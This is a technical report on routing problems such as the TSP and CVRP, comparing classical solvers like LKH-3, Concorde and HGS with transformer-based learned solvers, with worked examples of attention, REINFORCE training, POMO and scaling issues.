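# Transformers as learned solvers for routing and other combinatorial problems, compared with classical and industrial solvers

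## Routing problems, the solvers industry uses, and how they are compared

A routing problem asks for the best route (for example, the shortest or cheapest) through a set of places, such as the addresses on a parcel van's round or the holes to be drilled in a circuit board. It is a kind of combinatorial optimisation problem, which means a search for the best arrangement among a finite but very large number of possible ones. For most of the field's history, computers searched for good routes using rules that people wrote, and programs of this kind are called classical solvers. Since 2018 researchers have also trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to output routes directly. These networks are called learned solvers. In *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers*, Ba, Lin and colleagues (2026) counted 344 learned methods in the literature from January 2015 to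 November 2025. How good these methods look depends heavily on what they are compared with, and work on classical solvers began about seventy years earlier.

### Two problems, and what "NP-hard" means

The travelling salesman problem (TSP) is to find the shortest closed tour that visits each point in a set exactly once, given the distance between every pair of points. A specific case, such as a map of 500 customers, is called an instance.

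The capacitated vehicle routing problem (CVRP) adds a depot, a demand for each customer and a fleet of identical vehicles. Every route starts and ends at the depot, every customer is on exactly one route, and the total demand on a route may not exceed the vehicle's capacity. The aim is to minimise the total distance. A solver has to divide the customers among routes and order the stops on each route, and the quality of a division depends on how short its routes can be made. If one vehicle can carry everything, the CVRP becomes the TSP. *AILS-II* (Máximo, Cordeau and Nascimento, 2022) cites a study that put the potential savings from computerised routing at around 5 to 20% of total transport costs.

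Both problems are NP-hard. An algorithm that solved every instance of either one to optimality, in time that grew only as some fixed power of the number of customers, would yield similarly fast algorithms for a huge family of other hard problems and prove that the complexity classes P and NP are the same. Most computer scientists expect that no such algorithm exists. But NP-hardness concerns how solution time grows across all instances, including the hardest, so it implies nothing about how long a particular instance takes.

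William Cook, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, points out in a talk abstract on the website of the IBS Discrete Mathematics Group (2025) that an iPhone can find the best route between 22 cities "in a snap". The university's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a newspaper's claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years for the same task. That is roughly right for a machine that checks every tour, since there are 21!/2 tours of 22 cities, about 2.6 × 10¹⁹, and checking a billion of them a second would take some 800 years. No serious solver works this way. An optimal walking tour of 383 Korean mountain peaks took 0.88 seconds on a desktop computer, according to the University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea*. The CVRP is harder to solve exactly, and exact methods for it have generally stopped at a few hundred customers.

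### Building a tour and repairing it

Five points are enough to show the basic moves. A is at (0, 0), B at (0, 3), C at (4, 0), D at (6, 0) and E at (6, 3), and distances are straight-line.

The nearest-neighbour rule always goes to the closest point not yet visited. Starting from A, it goes to B (distance 3), then C (5, since E is 6 away), D (2) and E (3), and finally returns to A (6.71). The tour A–B–C–D–E–A has length 19.71. Its last leg crosses the leg from B to C, which is typical of the rule, because it picks short legs early and is left with long ones at the end. On randomly scattered points, its tours are on average about 25% longer than the shortest tour, and on some specially arranged maps it produces the longest possible tour.

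A 2-opt move removes two links from a tour and reconnects the pieces the other way round. Replacing B–C and E–A, which together measure 11.71, with B–E and C–A, which measure 10, gives the tour A–B–E–D–C–A, with length 18. All five points lie on the edge of a rectangle and this tour runs around it once, so no tour can be shorter. The gap is the excess over the optimal length, as a percentage of that length. The swap reduces it from 1.71/18, or 9.5%, to zero.

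Random insertion takes the points in random order and puts each one wherever it lengthens the tour least. Placing a point *a* between neighbours *i* and *j* lengthens the tour by d(i,a) + d(a,j) − d(i,j). If the tour so far contains the link A–D, inserting C there adds 4 + 2 − 6 = 0. Nearest neighbour and random insertion are construction methods, which build a solution from nothing, while 2-opt is an improvement method, which starts from a complete solution and keeps changing parts of it.

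On larger maps, 2-opt soon gets stuck in a tour that no single swap can shorten, although changing three or five links would. Lin and Kernighan gave the standard remedy in *An Effective Heuristic Algorithm for the Traveling-Salesman Problem*, a paper from the early 1970s. Their method breaks a link, joins the loose end to a nearby point, breaks a link there, and continues as long as the removed links are longer in total than the added ones, so the number of links exchanged is not fixed beforehand. Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University wrote the best-known implementation, LKH. Its third version, LKH-3, extends the method to vehicle routing by copying the depot once per vehicle, which turns a set of routes into one long tour, and by adding a penalty for overloaded vehicles. LKH-3 evaluates moves by penalty first, and by distance only if the penalty stays the same.

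Hybrid genetic search (HGS) works on a population of solutions instead of a single one. *Hybrid Genetic Search for the CVRP* (Vidal, 2020) presents a compact open-source version. Each round picks two parent solutions and removes their depot visits, which leaves two sequences of customers. The child gets a random stretch of the first sequence, then the missing customers in the order of the second. A routine called Split divides the child into vehicle routes optimally for that order, and local search then improves the routes, trying only moves between customers that are close together. HGS also keeps some solutions with overloaded vehicles, penalizing each unit of excess load, because the best solutions tend to be near the capacity limit. When it reduces the population, it ranks solutions both by length and by how much they differ from the solutions most similar to them, so that the population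 doesn't soon fill with near-copies of one solution.

AILS-II, by Máximo and colleagues, has a simpler basic procedure. It removes some customers from the current solution, either a cluster around a random point or a consecutive stretch of a route, and reinserts them elsewhere. Then it repairs any overloaded routes and runs a local search. It adjusts the number of customers removed as it goes, so that each new solution differs from the old one by a roughly constant amount. After 2,000 rounds without progress, it alternates at random between this procedure and new attempts that start from a pool of its best solutions. It is designed for large instances, on which an earlier version was too slow.

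### Proving that nothing shorter exists

All the methods so far are heuristics. They return a good solution, often an optimal one, with no evidence of how close it is to optimal. A few construction methods carry a general guarantee. The Christofides–Serdyukov algorithm, for example, returns a tour at most 1.5 times the optimal length when distances obey the triangle inequality, but 2-opt usually finds shorter tours in practice. To know how far a particular tour can be from optimal, one needs a lower bound, which is a length that no tour can be shorter than.

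The five points allow a crude lower bound on tour length. Every tour uses two links at each point, so its length is at least half the sum, over all points, of the two shortest links there. That sum is 32.21, so the bound is 16.11. This is enough to certify, without knowing the optimum, that the tour of length 18 is at most 11.8% longer than the shortest one.

Concorde, the leading exact solver for the TSP, refines the same idea. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* explains the steps. Each link gets a value between 0 and 1, fractions included, and the values of the links at every stop must add up to two. Minimising the total length under these rules is a linear program, which a computer solves quickly. Its answer is a lower bound because every real tour also obeys the rules. Concorde then adds rules that all tours satisfy but the current fractional answer breaks. For example,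 requiring the links leaving any group of stops to add up to at least two excludes separate small loops. Each added rule is called a cutting plane and can raise the bound.

When cutting planes stop helping, the solver branches. It splits the tours into those that use a certain link and those that do not, and bounds each group separately. If a group's bound is no better than the best tour already known, the solver can discard that group. Gurobi and CPLEX also use this method, called branch and bound, for problems unrelated to routing. Their users describe a problem with variables and constraints. For the CVRP, a typical variable is 1 if vehicle *k* drives from *i* to *j* and 0 otherwise.

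For the Korean bar tour, proving that the route was optimal took far longer than finding it. Helsgaun received the distance table on December 10, 2024 and had a first LKH tour within an hour. The next day he merged 47 LKH tours into one with a walking time of 15,386,177 seconds. That tour was optimal, but the whole computation that established this lasted three months and used about 44 years of processor time. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) describes a similar case, in which LKH had found the tour first and the proof took over 136 processor-years. The number of stops is a poor predictor of the processor time needed. An earlier tour of 49,687 British pubs took about 250 processor-years, although the Korean instance has far more stops. Cook's team had changed its strategy between the two, and the University of Waterloo page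 leaves open whether the new strategy was just lucky.

A lower bound on tour length limits how far a given tour can be from optimal, even when no one has proved which tour is shortest. For the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*, an instance made of towns and cities around the globe, Concorde's bound shows that Helsgaun's tour is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible tour.

### Which solvers count as industrial

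An industrial solver here means a classical solver strong and robust enough for practical use, whether a company sells it or anyone can download it. It need not prove that its solutions are optimal, because a dispatcher mostly needs a feasible plan on every map, including maps for which nobody tuned the software.

| Solver | Made for | Proves a lower bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Concorde | TSP | Yes |
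| Gurobi, CPLEX | Problems stated as variables and constraints | Yes |
| LKH-3 | TSP, CVRP and many variants | No |
| HGS, AILS-II | CVRP | No |
| OR-Tools, routing library | Routing with many side constraints | No |
| NVIDIA cuOpt, routing engine | Routing with many side constraints, on graphics processors | No |

Gurobi and IBM's CPLEX are commercial products. OR-Tools is Google's free, open-source toolkit. Concorde is available for academic research and needs a licence for anything else, according to the University of Waterloo's *Concorde TSP Solver*.

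The strongest baseline for a learned solver depends on the problem. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of eight combinatorial problems, uses LKH-3 for the TSP and HGS for the CVRP, and turns to Gurobi or CPLEX only where no specialised solver dominates. Beating Gurobi on vehicle routing within a few minutes is therefore weak evidence for a learned solver, because few specialists would use a general-purpose exact solver that way. HGS can also be too weak a baseline. Ba and colleagues note that papers on learned solvers usually compare against HGS and LKH-3, while recent work on heuristics has moved on to methods such as AILS-II for large instances.

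### Two gaps, and what a gap leaves out

The usual gap in the routing literature is (L − R)/R, where L is the solution's length and R is the optimal length or, if that is unknown, the best known length. This gap has no upper limit, so a tour three times as long as the reference has a gap of 200%. The primal gap, which Timo Berthold introduced for general optimisation, divides by the solution's own length, giving (L − R)/L. The same tour has a primal gap of 67%. No feasible solution can reach 100%, and Feng and colleagues assign that value to runs that produce no valid solution.

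The choice of gap definition hardly matters for good solutions, but it matters a great deal when a solver fails. The nearest-neighbour tour of the five points has a gap of 9.5% under the usual definition and 8.7% under the primal one. If a solver has a 1% gap on each of nine instances and runs out of memory on the tenth, its mean primal gap is 10.9%. The usual gap is undefined for the tenth instance, so an author may leave that instance out and report 1%. Ba and colleagues use the usual gap, but they report the number of instances solved next to the mean and count any gap above 100% as a failure.

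In work on exact solvers, "optimality gap" often means the distance between the best solution found and the solver's own proved bound. The survey *Machine Learning Augmented Branch and Bound for Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2024) distinguishes this quantity from the primal gap. In this report, the optimality gap is always the excess over the optimal or best-known solution, using the usual definition unless the text says "primal".

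Neither formula includes the time allowed. One heuristic may find a decent solution after a second and then barely improve, while another finds nothing for ten minutes and then produces a better solution, so which is better depends on the time limit. Rascoussier, Billot and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral*, ask that a study state its time limit, what work counts towards it, the number of processor threads and the class of machine. A solver's settings also affect its results. Under the same time budget, Ba and colleagues got better tours on large instances in less time by shortening the initial phase of LKH-3.

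Hardware can affect running times more than any other factor. One implementation of Lin–Kernighan took about 3,600 seconds on a random map of 10,000 cities on a machine from 1984 and 0.57 seconds on one from 2008, according to slides on the website of the US National Institute of Statistical Sciences (NISS). Comparing learned solvers with classical ones is harder still, because learned solvers run on graphics processors, most classical solvers do not, and there is no agreed way to convert running times between the two. Feng and colleagues gave every solver one processor core and up to an hour per instance, also gave the neural solvers a graphics card, and reported times for reference only.

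The reference solution may also not be optimal. For large CVRP instances nobody knows the optimum, and some papers measure against the best solution LKH-3 or HGS found in a limited run. If that solution is 2% above the optimum, a solver with a reported gap of zero is also 2% above it. A new solver that beats the reference gets a negative score. For example, the optimal tour of the five points has a gap of −8.7% when measured against the nearest-neighbour tour. When Rascoussier and colleagues updated 54 of their 212 reference values, all negative scores disappeared, but the ranking of the solvers did not change.

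### What "trained end to end" means

A solver trained end to end takes coordinates and demands as input and outputs a solution, or a series of moves that leads to one. Training adjusts all the network's parameters to produce short routes, or to match good routes that another solver has found. The nearest-neighbour heuristic follows a rule that a person wrote, which is to visit the closest remaining customer next. A learned solver of the same construction type instead scores every remaining customer using a rule learned in training. People still make many design choices, such as whether the network appends customers one at a time and how to stop it from overloading a vehicle.

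Some researchers instead put a network inside a classical solver, for instance to choose where branch and bound should branch. These hybrids still give a proven lower bound, which end-to-end solvers do not, so Ba and colleagues class learned routing solvers as heuristics.

Researchers give two reasons for wanting learned solvers. The first is that they could reduce the work of designing heuristics by hand. Good heuristics take years of trial and error, and Vidal released his code partly because reimplementing a modern routing algorithm had become so laborious. If a network could learn the rules from examples, handling a new kind of constraint might require a new round of training instead of a new research project. The second reason is speed. A network's computation consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can score many customers and many instances in parallel.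 Lin–Kernighan is much harder to parallelize because each exchange in its chain depends on the last. Learned solvers share this second advantage with cuOpt, which runs hand-written heuristics on graphics processors.

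## How a transformer builds a route and how it is trained

The attention model, which dates from 2018, is the standard design for a learned solver that builds routes one stop at a time. It grew out of two earlier systems that are no longer used, although later solvers kept the output step of one and the training method of the other.

### Pointer networks, 2015 and 2016

In 2015 the usual network for turning one sequence into another, such as an English sentence into a French one, picked each output word from a fixed vocabulary. In a tour, the possible outputs are the cities on the map, so their number changes with the map. A network built for 20 cities could not handle 50, and every map size needed its own network. *Pointer Networks* (Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly, 2015) avoided this by having the network choose among its own inputs, which here are the cities.

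Their system contains two recurrent networks, a type that processes a sequence item by item and updates an internal state as it goes. The first turns each city *j* into a vector eⱼ, which is a list of numbers. The second produces a vector d that represents the tour so far. Each city then gets a score:

uⱼ = v · tanh(W₁eⱼ + W₂d)

Training sets the vector v and the matrices W₁ and W₂. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

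p(j) = exp(uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(uₖ)

There is one score per city, however many cities there are, so the same parameters fit a map of any size.

Vinyals and colleagues trained the network on a million random maps, each paired with a tour from a classical algorithm. Trained on maps of 5 to 20 cities, the network produced 20-city tours with an average length of 3.88, against an optimum of 3.83. On 50-city maps, its tours averaged 7.66, compared with 5.79 for the Christofides algorithm combined with 2-opt. The network could also repeat or skip a city. Above 20 cities, it found no valid tour for at least 10% of maps, so Vinyals and colleagues restricted the search to valid tours.

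In *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Bello, Pham and colleagues kept the pointer network and made two lasting changes. They set the score of every visited city to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero, so every output is a valid tour. They also trained the network by reinforcement learning, without solved examples. The network samples a tour, a few lines of code compute its length, and training makes short tours more probable. The reward is the negative tour length.

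On random maps of 100 cities, a network trained by reinforcement learning produced tours averaging 8.30, or 6.8% above the optimum of 7.77, with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable city. A pointer network that Bello and colleagues trained on a million optimal tours averaged 10.81, or 39% above the optimum. Part of this difference may come from the implementation, because they also reported that their supervised networks did worse than those of Vinyals and colleagues. At 50 cities they used the figure Vinyals and colleagues had published, and the averages were closer, at 5.95 for reinforcement learning and 6.09 for supervised learning, even though the supervised network had been trained on only approximate tours.

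### The attention model, step by step

The cities on a map have no inherent order, but a recurrent network has to read them in sequence, and the sequence affects its output. In a related task, finding the outer boundary of a set of points, Vinyals and colleagues saw accuracy fall when the boundary points came late in the input. *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2018) replaced the recurrent networks with a transformer, which processes all locations at once. Its encoder runs once per map, and its decoder runs once per stop.

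The encoder first turns the coordinates xᵢ of each location into a vector of 128 numbers, called an embedding:

hᵢ = Wxᵢ + b

In the CVRP, xᵢ also contains the customer's demand as a fraction of the vehicle's capacity, and the depot has its own W and b.

At this point each embedding describes one location in isolation. Self-attention mixes in information about the others. Three matrices turn every embedding into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The match between one location's query and another's key determines how much of the other's value flows in:

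aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

hᵢ′ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

Here d is the number of entries in each key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores moderate. The layer runs eight of these computations, called heads, in parallel with separate matrices and combines their results. A small network then processes each location's vector separately. After both the attention step and the network step, the layer adds the step's output to its input and rescales the sum.

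Kool and colleagues stacked three such layers. On maps of 20 cities, a version with no layers produced tours about 10.5% longer than optimal. One layer reduced the excess to about 1%, and three reduced it to about 0.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the first exchange of information between cities.

Language models add a position code to each word because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words but mean different things. The attention model leaves these codes out. Its sums run over all locations and don't depend on their order, so reordering the customers reorders their embeddings without changing them. With position codes, the network would have to learn from examples that the order of the list is irrelevant. Araya, Rojas and colleagues (2026) describe this omission as common in transformers that construct tours, in *What Makes a Transformer Solve the TSP?*

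The decoder starts each step from a context vector, made by joining several vectors end to end. For the TSP these are the average of all embeddings, the embedding of the current city and the embedding of the starting city:

c = [h̄, h(current), h(start)]

This is enough because the rest of the task is to find a short path from the current city, through all unvisited ones, back to the start. The order of the earlier stops no longer matters. In the CVRP every route ends at the depot, so the remaining capacity D takes the place of the starting city:

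c = [h̄, h(current), D]

One more round of attention, from the context to the locations still available, produces a query q. The decoder compares it with a key for each location:

uⱼ = 10 · tanh(q·kⱼ/√d) if location *j* is allowed, and −∞ if it is not

The tanh function keeps scores between −10 and 10. Bello and colleagues had found that this limit helps the network explore alternatives. A softmax over these scores gives the probability of each next stop.

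Suppose three cities, F, G and H, are still unvisited and have scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65, which add up to 11.76. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The visited cities contribute exp(−∞), which is zero. Greedy decoding picks F, while sampling picks G about 23% of the time. The decoder then updates the context and the mask and repeats the calculation for the two remaining cities. The probability of the whole tour is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

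In the CVRP, the mask also excludes customers whose demand exceeds the remaining capacity and prevents two depot visits in a row. Returning to the depot restores the full capacity. The network therefore cannot overload a vehicle, whatever its parameters. Masking works this well only when it is quick to check whether a choice still leaves a valid plan. Bello and colleagues give the counterexample of customers who accept visits only at certain times. An early choice can make a later appointment impossible, and detecting this may take a search nearly as hard as the original problem.

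Unlike a language model's decoder, this one does not attend to its own earlier outputs, so each step takes little computation. But the encoder's embeddings stay fixed as the set of unvisited locations shrinks, which is why some later models moved most of the computation into the decoder.

### From tour lengths to parameter changes

Before training, the probabilities are close to arbitrary. To improve them, one needs to know how the expected tour length changes with each parameter. Let p(π) be the probability that the network produces tour π on a given map, and L(π) the length of that tour. The expected length is:

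J = Σ p(π)L(π)

The sum runs over all tours. The gradient ∇J lists the slope of J with respect to every parameter. The length of any particular tour does not depend on the parameters, so:

∇J = Σ L(π)∇p(π)

This sum has far too many terms to compute. But ∇log p(π) equals ∇p(π)/p(π), which allows a substitution:

∇J = Σ p(π)L(π)∇log p(π)

The right-hand side is an average over tours that the network produces, so a sample of those tours gives an estimate of it. Ronald Williams published this method, called REINFORCE, in 1992.

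In this form the estimate is correct on average but very noisy. All lengths are positive, so every sampled tour pushes its own probability down, and good tours gain only because bad ones get a harder push. The remedy is to subtract a baseline b, a number that does not depend on the sampled tour:

∇J = average of (L(π) − b)∇log p(π)

Subtracting b leaves the average gradient unchanged. The extra term is b times Σ p(π)∇log p(π). This sum equals Σ∇p(π), which is the gradient of the total probability. The total probability is always one, so its gradient is zero.

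Training moves the parameters θ a small step η against the gradient:

θ ← θ − η(L(π) − b)∇log p(π)

If the sampled tour has length 5.2 and the baseline is 5.0, the factor L − b is +0.2, so the parameter update lowers log p(π) and makes the tour less likely. A tour of length 4.9 would give a factor of −0.1 and become more likely.

Suppose the tour of length 5.2 went to G in the example above, where G had a probability of 0.23. The slope of log p(G) is 1 − 0.23 = 0.77 with respect to G's score, −0.63 with respect to F's and −0.14 with respect to H's. If the update acted directly on the scores with a step size of 1, G's score would fall from 1.00 to 0.85, while F's would rise from 2.00 to 2.13 and H's from 0.50 to 0.53. G's probability would fall from 0.23 to 0.19, and F's would rise from 0.63 to 0.68. Actual training changes the matrices that produce the scores, in much smaller steps, and combines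 the results from hundreds of maps in each update.

The choice of baseline matters because some maps need longer tours than others. If b is a running average of recent tour lengths, even the optimal tour of a spread-out map can count as bad. Bello and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a critic, to predict the expected length for each map. Kool and colleagues used a simpler greedy-rollout baseline, which is the length of the tour that a frozen copy of the network builds on the same map by greedy decoding. After each round of training, they compared the current network with the frozen copy on 10,000 maps and replaced the copy only if the improvement was statistically significant.

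Kool and colleagues tested the pointer network and the attention model with each baseline on maps of 20 cities, to separate the effect of the network from that of the baseline. In the first of two runs, which used the learning schedule that worked best for the pointer network, the pointer network had an optimality gap of 2.01% with a critic and 1.63% with the rollout baseline. The attention model had gaps of 0.88% and 0.33%. Both changes reduced the gap, and in this test the new network reduced it more than the new baseline did.

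On 100 cities, greedy decoding had a gap of 4.53%, compared with 24.73% for the nearest-neighbour rule and 7.59% for farthest insertion, a classical construction method. Greedy decoding built tours for 10,000 maps in six seconds on a graphics card. Picking the best of 1,280 sampled tours per map reduced the gap to 2.26% but took an hour. Concorde found optimal tours for the same maps in three minutes on a machine with 32 virtual processors.

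Kool and colleagues said they wanted one method for many problems, not one that outperformed Concorde. They applied the same settings to several problems besides the TSP, changing only the inputs, mask, context and objective. One was the orienteering problem, in which a traveller collects as many prizes as possible within a distance limit. With 100 locations, sampling came within 2% of a specialised genetic algorithm. This is better evidence than the TSP figures that learning could reduce design work, although people still had to write the mask and context for each problem.

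### POMO and the symmetry of tours

A closed tour can start at any of its cities, so F–G–H–F and G–H–F–G are the same tour. The attention model nevertheless has to choose a first city, and all its later choices depend on that one. *POMO* (Kwon, Choo and colleagues, 2020) removes this choice. For a map of 100 cities, it builds 100 tours in parallel, one from each city, and trains on all of them. The encoder still runs only once per map, so the time for a round of training rose only from six minutes to seven.

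The baseline b is the average length of the same 100 tours. If three tours measure 5.2, 5.0 and 4.8, the average is 5.0 and the factors L − b are +0.2, 0 and −0.2, so the longest tour becomes less likely and the shortest more likely. With the rollout baseline, a greedy tour of 4.8 would give factors of +0.4, +0.2 and 0, and none of the three tours would be made more likely. Kwon and colleagues point out that this is usual, because sampled tours seldom beat greedy ones. They also argue that a network compared only with a close copy of itself can settle early into a state where both are mediocre in the same way, and that comparing many different tours makes this less likely.

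To isolate the effect of training, Kwon and colleagues trained the same network both ways and had each version build one greedy tour per map. On 100 cities the gap fell from 3.51% with the rollout baseline to 1.07% with POMO. (Their attention model had six encoder layers instead of three, which may be one reason why its gap is smaller than the 4.53% that Kool and colleagues reported.)

The symmetry is weaker in the CVRP because routes start at the depot and only some customers can come first in an optimal plan. Kwon and colleagues could not tell which, so they started from every customer. On 100 customers, the gap of a single greedy solution still fell from 6.72% to 3.00%. These gaps are measured against a single run of LKH-3, so the gaps to the optimum are somewhat larger.

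Researchers still train models from many starting points, using the average result as the baseline. *Cluster-Aware Attention-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pickup and Delivery Problems* (2026), for example, describes a model trained this way for vehicles that both collect and deliver goods.

### Learning from solved instances or from tour lengths

Supervised training needs a classical solver to provide a good tour π* for every training map. These tours are the labels, and the solver that makes them is often called the teacher. Training then maximises the probability of each correct step, given the correct steps before it:

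Σₜ log p(π*ₜ | π*₁, …, π*ₜ₋₁)

Supervised training, like REINFORCE, changes the log-probability of tours. It always raises the probability of the one tour that a solver produced for each map. In REINFORCE, the network generates the tours itself, and training raises or lowers their probabilities depending on their lengths.

Labels give the model feedback on every step, whereas reinforcement learning scores a whole tour by its length, so 99 good choices and one bad one all get the same feedback. Ba and colleagues list this sparse feedback and the memory needed to store whole tours during training as weaknesses of reinforcement learning. Accordingly, Vinyals and colleagues used a million labelled maps, while Kool and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning, generated 128 million maps for each TSP size. Supervised training can also process all steps of a known tour in parallel, as the 2024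 model CycleFormer does.

Supervised training, however, uses only partial tours that the solver made. At run time the network extends its own partial tours, and one poor choice may lead to a partial tour unlike any in its training data. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the network trains on the results of its own decisions. It also rewards equally short tours equally, while a supervised objective counts any departure from the solver's tour as an error, even if the resulting tour is just as short.

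Optimal labels can be computed for small TSPs, although papers that favour reinforcement learning often say that such labels are unavailable. Bello and colleagues measured an average of 0.22 seconds for Concorde on 100 cities, so a million labels would take one processor about two and a half days. The lack of optimal labels is a much stronger argument for reinforcement learning on the CVRP. LKH-3 needed 13 hours for 10,000 instances with 100 customers on the 32-processor machine that Kool and colleagues used. At that rate, a million labels would take about 54 days, with no proof that any of them was optimal. For a new problem with unusual constraints, there may be no good solver to produce labels.

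Ba and colleagues write that supervised training is bounded by the quality of its labels and unlikely to surpass the solver it imitates. The early results broadly agree, with one exception. Vinyals and colleagues trained a pointer network on 50-city tours from a weak algorithm, and the network's tours averaged 6.42 in length, compared with 6.46 for the algorithm's. Possibly the algorithm's mistakes varied from map to map, so the network learned the general pattern without learning every mistake. A second network, trained on better tours averaging 5.79, reached only 6.09, which was still clearly better than the first network. Better labels are thus harder to surpass but produce a better network, and no network can surpass optimal labels.

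Reinforcement learning doesn't limit a network to the quality of a classical solver's tours, since it makes any tour shorter than the baseline more likely. But the network may still not beat the best solvers. POMO's best setting produced tours 0.14% longer than the optimum on 100 cities and routes 0.32% longer than LKH-3's on 100 customers.

Supervised and reinforcement learning can be combined. *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search* (2026) describes a pointer network that was first trained to predict optimal tours, then trained by reinforcement learning to shorten the tours it generated. Some supervised models need a classical solver less because they make their own labels, repeatedly rebuilding parts of their tours and training on the improved versions.

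### Spending more computation at run time

A greedy tour uses very little computing time, and one early mistake can spoil it. Since measuring a tour takes almost no time, a simple remedy is to build many tours and keep the shortest. Kwon and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on random maps of 100 cities:

| Training | Tours per map | Gap | Time for 10,000 maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout baseline | 1 greedy | 3.51% | 2 seconds |
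| Rollout baseline | 1,280 sampled | 1.98% | 22 minutes |
| Rollout baseline | 8 greedy, on flipped and rotated maps | 1.67% | 14 seconds |
| POMO | 1 greedy | 1.07% | 2 seconds |
| POMO | 100 greedy, one from each city | 0.46% | 11 seconds |
| POMO | 800 greedy, from each city on 8 versions of the map | 0.14% | 1 minute |

Sampling draws each next city at random according to its probability. The temperature, a number T that divides all scores before the softmax, controls how varied the tours are. With T = 2, the probabilities of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 in the earlier example become 0.48, 0.29 and 0.23. Drawing more samples gives shorter tours, but with diminishing returns. For the pointer network of Bello and colleagues on 100 cities, each tenfold increase between 1,280 and 1.28 million samples shortened the average tour by only about half a percent.

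The eight versions of the map come from the quarter turns and reflections that leave a square unchanged. For instance, replacing each point (x, y) with (1 − x, y) gives a mirror image. The shortest tour visits the cities in the same order on every version, but the network works from raw coordinates and nothing in its design makes it treat the versions alike, so it may make a mistake on one and avoid it on another. In the table, eight such tours beat 1,280 samples with about a hundredth of the computation. On the CVRP with 50 customers, however, sampling did better, with a gap of 2.11% against 2.81%.

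Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial tours, say ten. At each step it extends each of them by every allowed city and keeps the ten most probable results. This can keep a tour whose first steps looked slightly worse than the greedy choice. But because beam search ranks partial tours by probability, it helps only to the extent that the network assigns higher probabilities to shorter tours. In results that Kool and colleagues reported for an earlier reinforcement-learning network, a beam of ten reduced the gap on 100 customers from 10.12% to 8.39%.

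All these methods leave the network's parameters unchanged, but active search, which Bello and colleagues introduced, continues training on the one map being solved. It repeatedly samples a batch of tours and updates the parameters by REINFORCE, keeping the shortest tour found so far. Because there is only one map, a running average of tour lengths is a good enough baseline. Active search can also start from an untrained network, and the result then does not depend on the kinds of map in a training set.

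It was the most accurate method that Bello and colleagues tried on 100 cities, but it was very slow. Starting from a trained network, it took 12,000 seconds per map to reach an average length of 7.83, which is 0.8% above the optimum. Starting from an untrained network, it reached 8.19 after 25 hours. OR-Tools, using guided local search, found tours averaging 7.77 in about three minutes, which matches the optimum to two decimals. Concorde took 0.22 seconds, including the time to prove that its tours were optimal.

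## How the models were changed to handle thousands of customers

A network trained on maps of 100 cities can also run on a map of 1,000, since it only has to compute more scores, but its tours get much worse. *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Heavy Decoder* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports tests in which POMO's gap rose from 0.13% on 100 cities to 41% on 1,000. Training on large maps from the start is hard because optimal labels take a long time to compute and reinforcement learning has to store very long tours. Researchers have therefore changed the networks so that what they learn on small maps carries over to large ones, and have looked for ways to train on large maps with less time and memory.

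### Why the early models stall

The attention model reuses the same embeddings at every stop, although they contain information about customers already served. A language model similarly stores its results for earlier words to avoid recomputing them. *Rethinking Light Decoder-based Solvers for Vehicle Routing Problems* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model's stored results stay relevant because the text only grows, whereas more and more of the information in the routing model's embeddings becomes irrelevant as the set of unvisited customers shrinks.

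Attention also spreads out as the number of cities grows. Suppose one nearby city scores 5 and every other city scores 0. With 100 cities, the nearby one gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 99), or 60% of the attention. With 10,000, it gets 1.5%. *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers* (Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues, 2026) measured a related effect in a transformer trained on 100-city maps. The model attended mostly to close neighbours on maps of that size but lost this preference on 1,000-city maps.

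The third obstacle is the computation and memory that attention requires. An attention layer scores every node against every other, so the number of scores grows with the square of the number of nodes. At 50,000 nodes, a single attention head computes 2.5 billion scores, which take up 10 gigabytes at four bytes each.

Stale embeddings do less harm than one might expect. Huang and colleagues took CVRP instances with 100 customers, added 100 random ones, and ran POMO's encoder on all 200. They then gave the decoder only the embeddings of the original 100, so the extra customers acted like customers already served. The gap rose from 1.0% to 1.9%. On instances with 500 customers, the same treatment did not increase the gap.

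The decoder seems to be the weaker part. In a version of POMO without normalisation layers, adding two encoder layers reduced the gap on 1,000 customers from 33% to 30%, while a stronger decoder reduced it to 18%. In the original design, the decoder's query is a weighted average of vectors that the encoder has already fixed, and the current position and remaining capacity affect only the weights. Huang and colleagues added both directly to the query and passed the result through a small network. The extra work per step does not depend on the number of customers. Together with a distance term and more varied training instances, this change reduced the gap to LKH-3 on 1,000 customers from 111% to 6.8%.

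### Running the network again at every stop

A more thorough remedy is to recompute the embeddings after each choice. *BQ-NCO*, by Drakulic, Michel and colleagues (2023), uses the fact that the order of earlier stops doesn't affect the remaining choices. If a tour has gone from F through G to H, the rest of it is a smaller problem of the same kind, with a fixed start at H and a fixed end at F.

The resulting solver, BQ, therefore deletes G and treats the remaining problem as a new instance. It adds one learned vector to the embedding of the start and another to that of the end, runs the whole network, picks a city, and repeats. The encoder and decoder are no longer separate. Many different partial tours leave the same remaining problem, and BQ handles them all identically, whereas a network that receives the partial tour has to learn that they are equivalent. The method requires every partial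 solution to leave a problem of the same kind as the original. This holds for the TSP, the CVRP and several other problems, provided they are defined so that the start and end may differ.

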